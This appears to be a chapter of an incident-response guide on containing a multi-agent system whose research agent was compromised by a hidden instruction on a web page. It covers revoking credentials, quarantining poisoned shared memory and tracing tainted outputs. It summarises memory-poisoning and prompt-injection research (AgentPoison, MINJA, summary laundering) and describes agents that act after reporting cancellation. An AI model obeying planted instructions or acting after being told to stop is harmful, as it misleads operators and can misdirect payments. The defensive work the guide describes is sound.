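Software that receives a request to cancel a task may not be able to interrupt work in progress. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks using small programs with no language model. Every framework had at least one setup in which a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled. The result could depend on a detail no responder would see. In three frameworks, a tool stopped cleanly when it was written in a form Python could interrupt, but the same tool completed its action when it ran on a separate thread.

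The frameworks also handled timeouts differently. OpenAI's Agents SDK would not apply its built-in timeout to a tool it couldn't interrupt. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished and taken effect. Khan rates these faults below failures of human approval because each affects only one action in progress. In the supplier example, though, that action could be a €4,200 payment.

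The service that carries out an action is a more dependable place to stop it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested this with a worker program that had already scheduled an action. The worker acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the receiving service accepted the action in both tests. It also accepted the action in the one test where the controller had revoked the authority at its source. When the service also had an order to refuse anything under the old authority, it rejected the action both times. The tests ran locally with harmless records in place of payments, so they demonstrate the logic but provide little evidence of how a real payment provider would respond.

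### The first hour

Computer forensics has a long-standing rule that investigators first copy whatever will disappear soonest. This rule and the need to stop the agent together give the following order for Tuesday afternoon.

1. **14:45, freeze the agent and copy its volatile state.** Volatile state is whatever vanishes when a program ends: input text that the harness hasn't logged yet, running subprocesses, open connections and temporary files. The team also copies the list of tokens, sub-agents and delegations, since it will need that list for the next step.
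2. **15:00, revoke.** This covers the main credential, the tokens, the sub-agents' credentials and any open sessions.
3. **15:05, hold the queues and disable the schedules.** Tasks stay in the queue, where they are evidence and may be legitimate work, but no agent can collect them.
4. **15:10, make shared memory read-only.** The team saves a copy and turns off any job that deletes or summarises old entries.
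5. **15:15, decide which downstream agents to pause.**

Freezing suspends the agent's process with its memory intact, whereas killing it may erase that memory and the agent's temporary files. Freezing doesn't help if an outsider has stolen the agent's credentials, because the outsider can use them from another machine. In that case, or if the agent is in the middle of a harmful action that freezing can't stop, the team should revoke the credentials first and accept the loss of evidence. Otherwise it should set a time limit for copying the evidence, such as 15 minutes, and revoke the credentials when it expires.

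Stopping an agent can also trigger other tasks. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers shutting down agents under test, describes a task that starts when an agent stops sending a regular signal. Responders have to disable such a task before they freeze the agent. The paper recommends recording everything each agent starts or delegates, so that a shutdown program can find the related work.

The team should disable the agent's identity in this hour but not delete it. South warns that revoking only an identity's credentials may leave its registration and trust relationships in place, and recommends permanently removing the identity from every connected system. CoSAI's decommissioning steps include erasing private keys and purging sensitive data. Both measures are sound after the investigation, but on Tuesday afternoon they would destroy evidence.

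Making the memory read-only stops agents from adding copies and summaries of the false account number. Until the team quarantines the 20 entries already there, agents can still read them. Agents can also still message each other, so any agent left running may be spreading tainted data.

### Which downstream agents to pause

In the first hour, the list of agents known to be exposed is almost certainly too short, so pausing only those agents could leave other exposed agents running. The planner is on the list because it received 40 messages. Responders might then quickly search the retrieval log for the research agent's 20 memory entries, find that the payment agent read none of them, and clear it. But the payment agent had read entry 412, the planner's summary of a false message. Finding that connection takes a proper trace, and the payment agent could pay several invoices in the meantime.

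Valid authority does not show that an agent is safe to leave running. *VERA* (2026) describes how to revoke a single delegation while keeping active any agent that has another valid source of authority. This avoids stopping legitimate work when the problem is a delegation. The payment agent would pass that test because it has the planner's permission, but it would still have the wrong account number. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) therefore considers separately whether a security event should restrict a downstream agent before its credentials are revoked, or independently of revocation.

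Pausing every agent avoids these mistakes but causes other problems. Runs stop halfway, perhaps after an order is placed but before it is confirmed. If one of the agents watches for fraud or handles urgent customer requests, pausing it may do more harm than the tainted data. If a company always pauses everything, an attacker can also halt its business just by triggering a false alarm. False alarms happen without attackers too. In *Optional Traps*, the legitimate agent already had the correct key, but it fetched and used the bait credential and lost its access.

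A team can often avoid the choice by holding external actions for approval instead of stopping whole agents. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example of an invoice agent, responders can turn off automatic payments and require human approval. The supplier company could let the mail agent draft emails and the records agent prepare database changes, with a person releasing each one. The person approving a payment would have to confirm the account number with the supplier over a known phone line, because the shared memory contains the same false number.

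For five agents with one shared memory, the company should pause the planner and the payment agent at once and hold the external actions of the other two, because a misdirected payment may be unrecoverable and delaying an invoice by an hour does little harm. In a fleet of thousands, the same reasoning supports holding irreversible actions by every agent whose exposure the team can't rule out, and letting everything else run under closer logging. Without retrieval logs, the team may have to hold irreversible actions across the whole fleet. The team restores paused agents later, during the repair.

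### Checking that the revocation worked

A confirmation from the identity provider shows only that it processed the revocation request. To find out whether the services comply, the team has to send each one a harmless request from an isolated machine, using the agent's old tokens, and see whether it refuses. The team should then check for surviving processes, pending tasks and remaining access, and repeat the checks after the longest token lifetime has passed and after the next scheduled job was due.

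| Observation after 15:00 | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A service accepts an old token | The agent's access continues there, and so does the compromise window |
| A service refuses a token that the team didn't send | Revocation works at that service, but something is still trying to use the agent's access |
| A new run has one of the research agent's runs as its parent | A sub-agent or scheduled task has survived |
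| A new entry appears in the read-only memory | Some program has another way to write to the store |
| The shared portal login is active while the mail agent is paused | The research agent or an outsider is still using the account |

Requests denied after a revocation are worth counting because they can show that the revocation worked but the agent is still running. In *Optional Traps*, the gateway denied 58 requests from three agents after revoking them, including new attempts to use the bait credential minutes later.

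Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts on whether a withdrawn authority can still produce effects: it can, it can't, or the evidence doesn't settle it. A timeout or an unresponsive service never counts as proof that it can't, so the verdict is then "unsettled" unless other evidence shows that some of the work is still live. Two empty queues don't prove that all work has ended either, because a message may have left the first queue after the team checked the second. The team has to match each message sent with a receipt.

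The supplier's web portal may offer no way to list or close sessions. The team can ask the portal's operator to close the research agent's session and confirm it in writing. Until the operator confirms, the team should record the portal as unverified and treat the compromise window there as open.

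## Finding the agent's outputs in shared memory

Shared memory has been read-only since 15:10 on Tuesday, so the supplier company's team can turn to the research agent's 20 entries. The team has to find whatever other programs made from them, block agents from accessing both the entries and that derived material, and list the runs that had already read any of it. A team that skips this search may see an agent repeat the same false number for days and blame the model, even though the model is working normally and the notes it reads are poisoned.

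### Where copies end up

Shared memory usually consists of several stores, and text moves between them without anyone deciding that it should.

| Place | What it may hold | What a search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vector database | The text of each entry and its embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning | Embeddings marked as deleted but still on disk |
| Rolling summary, which a program rewrites as work goes on | A short version of many entries or messages | Earlier versions that agents read before the latest rewrite |
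| Message history | The 40 messages to the planner, word for word | Other conversations that quote them |
| Scratchpad, an agent's working notes during a task | Plans and half-finished reasoning | Notes belonging to a paused run, which come back when it resumes |
| Files | Reports, spreadsheets, instructions for agents | Copies outside the memory system, such as email attachments |
| Cache | Saved answers, tool results, partly processed model input | Copies that outlive the entry they came from |
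| Backups | All of the above on the day of the backup | Backups from inside the compromise window |
| Training data | Logs and notes set aside for training a later model | Anything a model has already learned, which no text search can find |

A single piece of software can keep several copies of an agent's output. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) read the code of Mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, and found a second database that holds raw messages and the history of each memory. When a user deletes a memory, version 2.2.1 writes the old text into that history. Models also copy details from one entry into another. In one of the paper's tests, a small model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into memories it wrote. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists pending plans and cached execution state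 as other places to check, because an agent can continue from these after the stored record is removed.

The team should read each store directly rather than through the agents' search tool. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inspected a case where Graphiti, a memory system that stores relations between people and things, had kept a malicious instruction word for word, but an ordinary query returned only facts that left it out. A responder relying on that query would have concluded that the store was clean.

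### Four searches, in order

The team searches shared memory by writer, then by time, then by recorded source, and finally by content. The later searches give less certain answers but find outputs that the earlier ones can't.

A search by writer returns every entry that carries the research agent's identity. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system built to support this, which records each entry's creator, the protocol it arrived through, a trust score, and the time and agent of every later change. In the supplier's store, the search finds the 20 entries within minutes. It misses anything that another agent or program wrote after reading them, and if several agents share an account, it also returns the other agents' entries.

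To search by time, the team lists every entry created or changed during the compromise window. It must check the time of the last change as well as the time of creation, because the agent may have added the false number to a supplier record from last year. The list will include other agents' legitimate work, so its entries are only suspect. It will also miss copies made after the window closed. In this incident, the team only has to search another ten minutes, up to when the memory became read-only, but a team that made its memory read-only on Thursday would have to search up to Thursday.

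To narrow the suspects by recorded source, the team looks for entries whose sources include any of the 60 outputs, then for entries that used those entries, and repeats this until a pass finds nothing new. The result depends on what the software counted as a source. Ameur and colleagues compare a cautious rule that lists everything in the model's input with one that lists only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the new text. The shorter list is tidier but can miss a source, since a model may copy one detail from an item that otherwise has little in common with what it writes. They prove that with the full list, an entry that can't be traced back to the suspect source doesn't depend on it, unless the same information also arrived by another route.

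The full list can make the family tree very large. If a model has *f* items in its input, and each has an independent chance *p* of being tainted, the probability that the entry it writes has no tainted source is (1 − *p*)^*f*. With 1% of items tainted, about 96% of new entries stay clean when the input has four items, but only about 27% do when it has 130. Ameur and colleagues measured almost the same effect in ten long conversations, where removing 1% of the turns affected 3.8% of the derived memories when the model wrote from four turns at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. Tainted entries in a real incident tend to concern the same few topics, so the spread may be smaller, but a company whose agents write from long inputs should expect to quarantine a lot of harmless text.

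This search misses every entry with no source record, so the team has to look for those by content. It searches first for the false account number, with and without spaces, and then for entries whose embeddings are close to those of the 20. Yang and colleagues sort copies of a malicious instruction into exact, transformed (the same meaning in other words) and fragmented (only part of the meaning). Searching for the number reliably finds only the exact copies and would miss a note reading "use this supplier's new account". The embedding search may find that note, along with many legitimate entries about the same supplier, so a person has to read the results.

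Some evidence supports prioritizing source records over content when searching shared memory. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test of seven procedures for recovering a store planted with 30 malicious entries. Each procedure was scored from 0 to 1 on how much poison it removed, how much useful memory it kept and whether the poison came back. Doing nothing and wiping the store both scored zero. Removing entries by untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. The test used the format's own reference store with the source field filled in, so the entries were better documented than those most responders will find.

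Logs of memory operations can't replace reading the entries. An agent that reads from memory and then sends an email may be doing ordinary work, so a log of only those two operations doesn't show whether the memory was poisoned. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) concludes that identifying a poisoned source requires inspecting the content or the operation's arguments.

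### How summaries hide where data came from

Searches by writer and by source can both miss a summary, because its writer is the summarising program and its format may have no place to list sources. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines coding agents that summarise their own history when it grows too long. The summaries have no field for origin, so a note taken from a file in a software project looks the same as one taken from the user's instructions. In some of these agents, an attacker can also plant a line that imitates the label for user messages, which the summary then records as a user request.

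Summarising can also make a claim sound more certain. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents' stored notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. A summary could turn "a web page gives a new account number" into "the supplier's account number is ...", which a later reader has less reason to question.

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking the finished summary for harmful content would catch such entries. They simulated 200 pairs of online discussions, and both discussions in a pair began with the same real post from a political forum. The first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other. All later agents had the same neutral instructions. A model kept a running summary of fewer than 80 words, and each later agent read that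 summary and the message it was answering. A classifier scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the limit for acceptable text.

Every summary passed, and those from the hostile discussions averaged 0.085, far below the limit. But agents that later read them wrote messages averaging 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the paired discussions. The summaries left out the insults but kept the sense of a fight between two sides.

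The agents had also read the preceding message, so the summary wasn't the only possible cause of the gap. When they saw the summary alone, the gap fell from 0.140 to 0.097. With a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 0.015. The effect seems real, but its size varies widely with the set-up.

The researchers also tried cleaning the text at two points. When a filter removed or rewrote hostile messages before the summariser read them, the gap fell to almost nothing (0.0004 to 0.0006). When a rule instead rewrote any finished summary that scored above 0.5, a gap of 0.086 remained. Both figures are hard to interpret, because the early filter also removed hostile text from the messages that later agents read directly, and the late rule should have found nothing to rewrite, since every summary scored below 0.5 without it.

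The experiment used short arguments between agents with no tools, and hostility differs from a false account number, since a search can show whether the number survived summarising. The experiment is more relevant to an output such as "supplier B has been difficult lately", whose slant can remain in a summary that keeps none of the original words. A responder who finds a summary made from such outputs should treat it as tainted because of its sources, even if it reads as harmless.

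### How a poisoned entry reaches unrelated tasks

A vector database returns the few entries whose embeddings are nearest to the query's, so an agent can retrieve a poisoned entry without asking for it specifically. The same entry can be retrieved again for every similar query until someone removes it.

*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack that plants entries an agent will retrieve when a request contains a chosen trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with fewer than one entry in a thousand poisoned, and ordinary performance dropped by less than 1%. Spot checks would usually miss poisoning this sparse. If one entry in a thousand is poisoned, a random sample of 100 will contain no poisoned entries about nine times in ten.

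*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that, unlike AgentPoison, doesn't require write access to the memory store. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker asks about patient A and adds that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent reasons from that claim and saves the exchange as an example for later. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the added text, until the memory contains an ordinary question about A paired with reasoning that leads to B. When a real user asks about A, the agent retrieves the example and follows it. Across the tests, 98.2% of injections and 76.8% of attacks succeeded.

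In a MINJA attack, the agent writes the poisoned records itself. An investigator who searches by writer will therefore find an agent that nobody has broken into, with valid credentials and a normal job. Each entry needs to record the user or session whose request led to it, as well as the agent that wrote it.

Dong and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but later tests on newer models still show the weakness. Yang and colleagues planted one malicious instruction in a tool result during an agent's first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the main model. The agent retrieved the poisoned content in 33% of later tasks with Graphiti and 90% with A-MEM. It carried out the attacker's aim in 8% of later tasks with Graphiti and 21% with A-MEM, so most exposed tasks did not end in the attacker's action.

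When tasks alternated between banking, travel, office work and team chat, and the attack text had been tuned to the memory system, poisoned memories also led agents in four of the five systems to sometimes carry out the attacker's aim during a task from another field. The attack succeeded less often when the memory store was fuller. After about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, it succeeded in no more than 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and in none with Letta.

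Yang and colleagues also found that agents that had retrieved the poison often wrote it back into memory in new entries. Depending on the memory system, between 1% and 8% of the tasks that retrieved any poison got it only from these later copies. With tuned text, the figure reached 18% in one system. A team that looked up only the original entries would have missed those tasks.

Removing the originals may not be enough either. In a survey revised in November 2026, Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that distil procedures from past work and reuse them. Removing the harmful procedures restored little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it. Lin and colleagues also find that defences have concentrated on the moment of retrieval, and that few evaluations test how prevention, containment and recovery work together.

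### Defences that fix an entry's origin when an agent writes it

If content checks can't tell a false account number from a true one, a system can judge entries by their origin. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) proposes a monitor outside the model that labels each entry by the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself, or an untrusted outside source. Anything made from untrusted data keeps the untrusted label, however many times an agent rephrases it. Before a consequential action such as a payment, the monitor checks where the important value came from. If it came from an untrusted entry, the payment goes through only when two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact payment.

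The guarantee is only that untrusted text can't cause a consequential action without such confirmation. Louck used a program to check every reachable state of a small model of the system, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and argues by hand that the result holds for larger ones. In tests on eight language models, undefended agents carried out 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised the text's origin. With the monitor, they carried out none, and every legitimate action with proper confirmation still went ahead. Louck wrote those scenarios, but the monitor also stopped all 1,152 attempts based on four attacks published by other researchers. Without the monitor, 38% of those attempts succeeded.

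All of this assumes that the monitor labels origins correctly and that the confirming sources are independent. When an attacker controlled two sources that shared one upstream provider, and the monitor counted them separately, 67% of attacks succeeded. A monitor that detected the shared provider stopped the attacks. The design doesn't prevent false information from influencing an answer to a question. Louck covers the memory of a single agent and leaves memory shared between agents out of scope.

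That last limit matters most for the supplier company. The false number came from a web page, so the monitor would have labelled it untrusted in the research agent's memory. The payment would have waited for confirmation only if that label had stayed attached to the number as it passed to the planner and then to the payment agent. Labels can also turn out to be wrong after an incident, because the monitor assigns them using the information available at the time. If the team discovers that a trusted tool was compromised for a week, everything the tool supplied that week still has a trusted label, and the team has to correct those labels.

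### Quarantine or deletion

Quarantining an entry means making it unreadable to agents while keeping it as evidence. A "do not use" flag is a weak way to do this because a program that queries the database directly may ignore it. It is safer to move the text and its embedding to a separate store that only investigators can open, and to leave a marker with the entry's identifier and version so that links in the provenance graph still have a target. The team also clears any caches. Quarantine doesn't remove the text from the input of a run that has already read it, so if that run is paused, it can't simply resume.

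When the team has to act quickly, quarantining suspect memory entries is better than deleting them. Some will turn out to be harmless, and the team can return those to service an hour later. It will also need the exact text of an entry to find copies and to test what an agent would have done without it.

Entries that mix malicious content with true information also call for caution. In the *memorywire* test, every automatic procedure that tried to preserve the rest of the store failed to remove a malicious instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate note. *memorywire* therefore quarantines such notes for a person to review. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning and its repair, counts a repair as failed if the harmful meaning survives or if harmless memory is removed with it. Harmless memory removed by quarantine can still be restored.

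The case for deleting an entry instead of quarantining it is that someone may restore a quarantined entry by accident, and the company may have a legal duty to erase any personal data in it. But ordinary deletion often leaves the information recoverable. In the largest test by Ameur and colleagues, an attacker who obtained all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 deleted secrets. Encrypting each entry with its own key and destroying that key only reduced the number to 67, because the secrets survived in entries made from the deleted ones. Their own system, LinEra, computes each entry's key from the keys of its sources, so destroying one source's key makes everything descended from it unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. The attacker recovered none of the deleted secrets when LinEra was used.

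LinEra suits a customer's request for erasure better than the first day of an investigation, because its deletions can't be undone and would destroy evidence. If the store contains summaries of whole sessions, LinEra could also delete most of it. The supplier company would do better to quarantine now and delete after it has finished the investigation and rebuilt a clean memory.

The team has to repeat the agents' usual queries to see whether they still return tainted text, and then scan the stores directly for the false number. An agent's failure to find an entry is weak evidence that the text is gone, since it may remain in a summary or a cache that another program reads.

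### The supplier company's 21 items

On Monday night a scheduled job merged 3 of the research agent's 20 entries into one summary and left the originals in place. The summary lists the job as its writer and has no source field.

| Search | What the supplier's team finds |
|---|---|
| By writer | The research agent's 20 entries |
| By time | Everything from the compromise window, with the summary as one suspect among many |
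| By recorded source | Nothing made from the 20 entries, because the summary lists no sources |
| By content | The summary, which contains the false account number and phrases from 3 of the 20 entries |

To confirm the match, an engineer checks which entries the job was set to read on Monday night. The team then quarantines the 20 entries and the summary. The summary also contains correct delivery times, but nobody can yet tell which of its statements are accurate.

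The search by source also finds entry 412, the planner's summary of message 17. The team quarantines it too but leaves it out of this count because it came from one of the 40 messages. To find everything else that came from those messages, the team must go through the planner's runs.

The team next looks up the 21 identifiers in the retrieval log. Thirteen runs read at least one of the original 20 entries. Another five read only the summary, so their logs contain none of the 20 identifiers. The team now knows of 18 runs exposed through these items. If it had stopped after the search by writer, it would have missed the five that read only the summary, any of which could have ended in a payment.

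## Tracing which agents received the outputs and what they did

The supplier company's team has to find more than the 18 runs that read the research agent's memory entries or their summary. The 40 messages reached other runs, and any exposed run may have written notes, sent messages or handed out tasks of its own. The team therefore searches the provenance graph forward, from the suspect outputs to the runs that read them and then to whatever those runs produced.

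### The forward search

```
tainted  = the suspect outputs
exposed  = an empty list
to_check = a copy of tainted

while to_check is not empty:
    take one item out of to_check
    for each run that read the item and is not yet in exposed:
        add the run to exposed, noting the item that led to it
        for each thing the run wrote, sent or delegated:
            if it is not yet in tainted:
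                add it to tainted and to to_check
```

A run "read" an item if the item was anywhere in its input. A delegated task is also an item, and the run that carries it out reads it, so the search follows delegations just as it follows messages and memory entries. A scheduled program that rewrites memory counts as a run.

The search needs a starting list, the logged records that link runs to data, and an end time. The supplier company's starting list has 61 items: the research agent's 60 outputs and the nightly summary of three of them. The team has to add the summary by hand because it lists no sources, so no link in the graph leads to it. The records agent and the mail agent are still running, so the team has to repeat the search later to cover anything they read after the end time.

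The search stops when no unchecked items remain. It always finishes, even if two agents have been sending the same message back and forth, because the log contains a finite number of runs and items and the search adds each one only once.

The trace produces a list of tainted items and a list of exposed runs, each with the chain that led to it. The team then lists the external actions those runs took. In the example, one chain goes from message 17 to the planner's run 93, then to entry 412, then to the payment agent's run 104, and ends in a payment of €4,200. This chain shows that the false account number could have reached the payment, but the team needs a separate test to find out whether it caused the payment. The team should also list every place where the trail ended because a record was missing, since a gap in the log otherwise looks the same as an output that no agent read.

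An exposed run can affect a later run without putting tainted text in its input. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that registers a data-cleaning tool under a common name and sets it to use one date format. A second agent calls the tool by name, expecting another format, and gets its dates wrong. An ordinary log records only a successful tool call. The search should therefore treat tool registrations, settings, scheduled events and deletions as writes. If an exposed run deletes the supplier's correct account number, for example, a later run may find only the false one.

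The search also needs the full record of what each run received and started. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues distinguish this record from a narrower view that shows which evidence supports which claim. A team that used only the narrower view would miss steps such as delegation, and could miss a false memory entry that caused an action without supporting any claim.

If an exposed run obeyed a hidden instruction, the team adds its agent's later outputs to the starting list and continues the search.

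### Origins in the study of break-ins

The method comes from investigations of ordinary computer break-ins. In 2003 Samuel King and Peter Chen presented BackTracker, which logs what programs do on a computer and works backwards from a sign of trouble, such as an unfamiliar program. It links two programs if one starts the other, or if one writes a file that the other later reads. King, Mao and colleagues extended it in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* to search forwards as well and to follow messages between machines.

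They tested the tool by releasing a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, on four web servers busy with artificial traffic. After an alarm on one server, the tool traced the worm back to the server where it had entered, then forward to the other two. The resulting graphs contained 251 events out of more than 1.6 million. In a harder test, an attacker broke into five of 12 machines one at a time through different weaknesses. The tool again found all the compromised machines, this time using a separate detector to choose which network messages to follow first.

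Searching backwards and then forwards also works for multi-agent systems. If the supplier company's staff had first noticed the €4,200 payment, they could have worked back through run 104, entry 412, run 93 and message 17 to the web page with the hidden instruction. The forward search should then start from that page, because another agent may have read it too.

### When nearly everything looks tainted

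A program that runs for days reads many inputs, and a cautious investigator has to assume that each one affected everything the program did afterwards. Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, call this problem dependence explosion (others call it dependency explosion). They staged an attack on a user who kept one email program and one browser open. In 29 minutes, the user visited 11 websites and viewed 14 emails, one of which linked to a malicious download. When the researchers traced the downloaded file back to the browser, they found 225 connections that could have supplied it.

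Forward searches have the same problem. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* describes a staged ransomware attack in which a forward search from the malicious program produced a graph with tens of thousands of nodes. Much of the surrounding activity was harmless, including a backup that copied the attacker's files along with the user's own. Another cause it describes is files that many programs read and write. On Linux, for example, command-line sessions share a history file, so each session appears to depend on all earlier ones.

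Agents can recreate both situations. A planner that keeps one conversation open for a week resembles the browser, because everything it has read may still be in its input. A rolling summary that every agent reads and updates resembles the history file. Once a tainted line enters the summary, every later reader is exposed, and everything those readers write is tainted. The search then returns most of the week's work, which is safe but gives the team little help in deciding what to check.

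An attacker can also cause this deliberately. King and colleagues warn that an intruder may generate extra activity to implicate innocent programs. A compromised agent could do the same by filling shared memory with harmless entries on popular topics, so that nearly every run reads one.

### Keeping the search small

The most effective remedy is to split long-running work into short pieces. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running programs and found that all were built around loops that handle one event at a time, such as a page request or an email. They treated each pass through the loop as a separate unit and recorded when data moved from one unit to another. This reduced the browser attack's graph from 354 links to 23. Across three staged attacks, the graphs were about 41 times smaller on average.

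The records of these handovers are essential. An earlier method split a program's activity at each network read and ignored connections between the pieces. Its graph of the browser attack had 145 links, fewer than half the original number, but lacked the path back to the malicious email.

An agent's activity is best traced by run. The team can then investigate only the planner's runs that received tainted data, instead of everything the planner has done since Monday morning. This works only if each run starts with fresh input. If the harness carries the whole conversation forward, every run after a tainted one also contains the tainted data.

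Time order narrows the search further. Suppose run 93 wrote an entry at 10:05 and first read tainted data at 10:15. That entry can't have come from that data, although the simple algorithm above would mark it as tainted. A more precise version stores the earliest time each run read something tainted and follows only what the run produced afterwards. If the search later reaches a tainted entry that run 93 read at 10:00, it has to move the stored time back and check the run again. Otherwise it would wrongly clear the 10:05 entry.

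Closeness in time is much weaker evidence. In the browser attack, the connection closest in time to the writing of the malicious file was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the file write. Investigators can use time order to rule items out, but they shouldn't assume that the last message an agent read is the one that misled it.

Labels on individual items can help with that choice. Email programs keep many messages open, so King and colleagues modified one to record which message the user was viewing and to link that message to any attachment the user opened. An agent's harness can compare each value in a tool call with the items in the run's input. If the account number in a payment appears in entry 412 and nowhere else in the input, the payment agent almost certainly took it from that entry.

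Finding no match proves much less than finding one, because a planner may choose supplier A based on a report whose wording appears nowhere in the final order. In ordinary software, investigators can follow individual bytes through a program, though Hossain and colleagues report that this makes the program two to ten times slower. Investigators can't trace a language model's output this way, because any word the model writes can depend on its whole input. The team should therefore use matches to decide which links to examine first, and keep every run that received tainted data on the list of exposed runs.

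Another approach lets suspicion fade as data passes from program to program. Hossain and colleagues give each program and file an integrity score from 0 to 1 and treat anything below 0.5 as suspicious. When a trusted program with score *s* writes to a file with score *x*, the file's new score is min(*s* + *a*, *x*), where *a* is a small allowance. With an allowance of 0.2, data that starts at 0 rises to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6 as three successive programs copy it into clean files, so after the third copy it no longer counts as suspicious. A trusted program's own score also recovers gradually if it keeps behaving normally. In their tests, the method made graphs 35 times smaller without missing any significant attacker activity.

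That success depends on how ordinary programs get compromised. The data usually has to exploit a weakness in each successive program, so it is less likely to compromise programs further along the chain. A false account number can spread between agents without exploiting any weakness, and the fourth agent can copy it as accurately as the first. Investigators tracing agents can reasonably use a score that fades with each hop to decide what to check first, but it is dangerous to stop following a branch because its score has faded.

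### Experiments on spread between agents

In one experiment, false or manipulated content became more common as it passed between agents. Wang built a pipeline of four agents, called Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator. All four used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, but each had its own instructions and working context. Wang injected content only at the Planner, using five scenarios with 20 variations each, for 100 pipeline runs per condition. A separate model judged whether each agent's output reflected the injected content. The table shows how many of the 100 runs had contaminated output at each stage when nothing checked the messages between agents.

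| Agent | Runs with contaminated output |
|---|---|
| Planner | 40 |
| Executor | 47 |
| Specialist | 72 |
| Validator | 75 |

At least one agent produced contaminated output in 78 runs. The Planner did so in only 40 of them, and in the other 38 the contamination first became visible at a later agent. An investigator who read the Planner's outputs and stopped wherever they looked clean would have missed almost half of the affected runs. In 39 of the 40 runs where the Planner's output was visibly contaminated, all three later agents also produced contaminated output.

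Wang repeated the experiment with a check at every handover that compared outputs with reference answers made before the injection. None of the 100 final outputs was contaminated, but in 60 runs at least one agent still produced contaminated output. A clean final answer therefore doesn't show that every agent's output was clean, and one of the agents may already have saved a false note or sent an email. This check is also a best case, because a company rarely has a known correct answer for each step.

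Checking an agent immediately after exposure can also miss effects that appear later. In a separate test with three models and four types of injected content, Wang questioned each model at intervals over 20 turns of conversation. In three of the 12 combinations of model and content, the model showed no effect at the start but a consistent effect by the last turn. Wang tested each combination only five times, so the experiment shows that delayed effects occur but not how common they are.

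The agent's job also made a large difference. With the same model and injection method, Wang found contamination in 98.9% of security-analysis tasks, 36.7% of information-retrieval tasks and 27.8% of code recommendations. A team can't use a rate measured on one type of agent to estimate how many of another agent's runs went wrong.

The increase from 40 to 75 runs is large, but the test used one older model in all four roles and only five artificial scenarios. The 20 variations of each scenario may also behave alike, in which case the 100 runs provide less independent evidence than 100 unrelated runs would. There is also no good evidence on how much a forward search would miss in such a system. Wang and colleagues catalogued benchmarks for tracing agents and found none that tests the complete chain from source to outcome.

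### How the layout of the agents matters

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, conclude from a survey of attacks that network structure, routing rules and memory sharing determine how quickly a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. In a group of five agents, the layout determines how many agents one agent's output could reach.

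| Layout | Other agents within reach after one hop | After two hops | Records to search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain, with the compromised agent first | 1 | 2 | The next agent's inputs |
| A star, with the planner at the centre and the compromised agent outside it | 1 | 4 | The planner's inputs and delegations |
| Every agent can message every other | 4 | 4 | All message logs |
| Any of these with one shared memory | 4 | 4 | The retrieval log |

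The supplier company's agents are arranged in a star around the planner and also share a memory. The planner's log shows every route that messages can take out of the research agent, but the agent's outputs can also reach other agents through the shared memory, without passing through the planner. A team that examined only the planner would miss those routes.

These figures are limits on reach, and the number of exposed runs also depends on how often agents read and pass on what they receive. If each exposed run exposes *m* further runs on average, and *m* stays below 1, a search that finds *n* runs at the first hop should find about *n*/(1 − *m*) in total, or 40 runs when *n* = 20 and *m* = 0.5. If *m* is 1 or more, exposure can spread to nearly every connected run. An ordinary message has one recipient, but a single popular memory entry can raise *m* above 1 because dozens of runs may read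 it.

How the agents are connected also affects how convincing a false claim becomes. Jing and colleagues describe attacks that spread through discussion and consensus among agents. If the planner receives the same account number from the records agent, the mail agent and shared memory, it may treat this as three separate confirmations. The team may find that all three trace back to a single message from the research agent.

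### Hops that leave the organisation

A forward search can follow outputs only as far as the logs go. King and colleagues could trace an attack only across machines that ran their logging software, and they warn that an attacker can interrupt the trace by going through a machine that doesn't run it. Agents can also interrupt the trace without an attacker, for example when one sends a task to another company's agent, whose logs only that company can search.

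Tainted data may also come back to the supplier company. Suppose the partner firm's agent stores the false account number and includes it in a report a week later. The report would look like new information from an independent source. Until the partner has answered, the supplier company should treat any reply to the task as tainted, along with anything else from that agent that could draw on the tainted data.

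The company should first ask the partner to preserve its logs, because they may expire while the two companies' lawyers discuss access. The request should include the exact text sent, the time and time zone, any run or trace identifier, and the false account number. It should also warn the partner not to give the text to an AI assistant, because the text may contain the hidden instruction. The company can then ask for specific facts.

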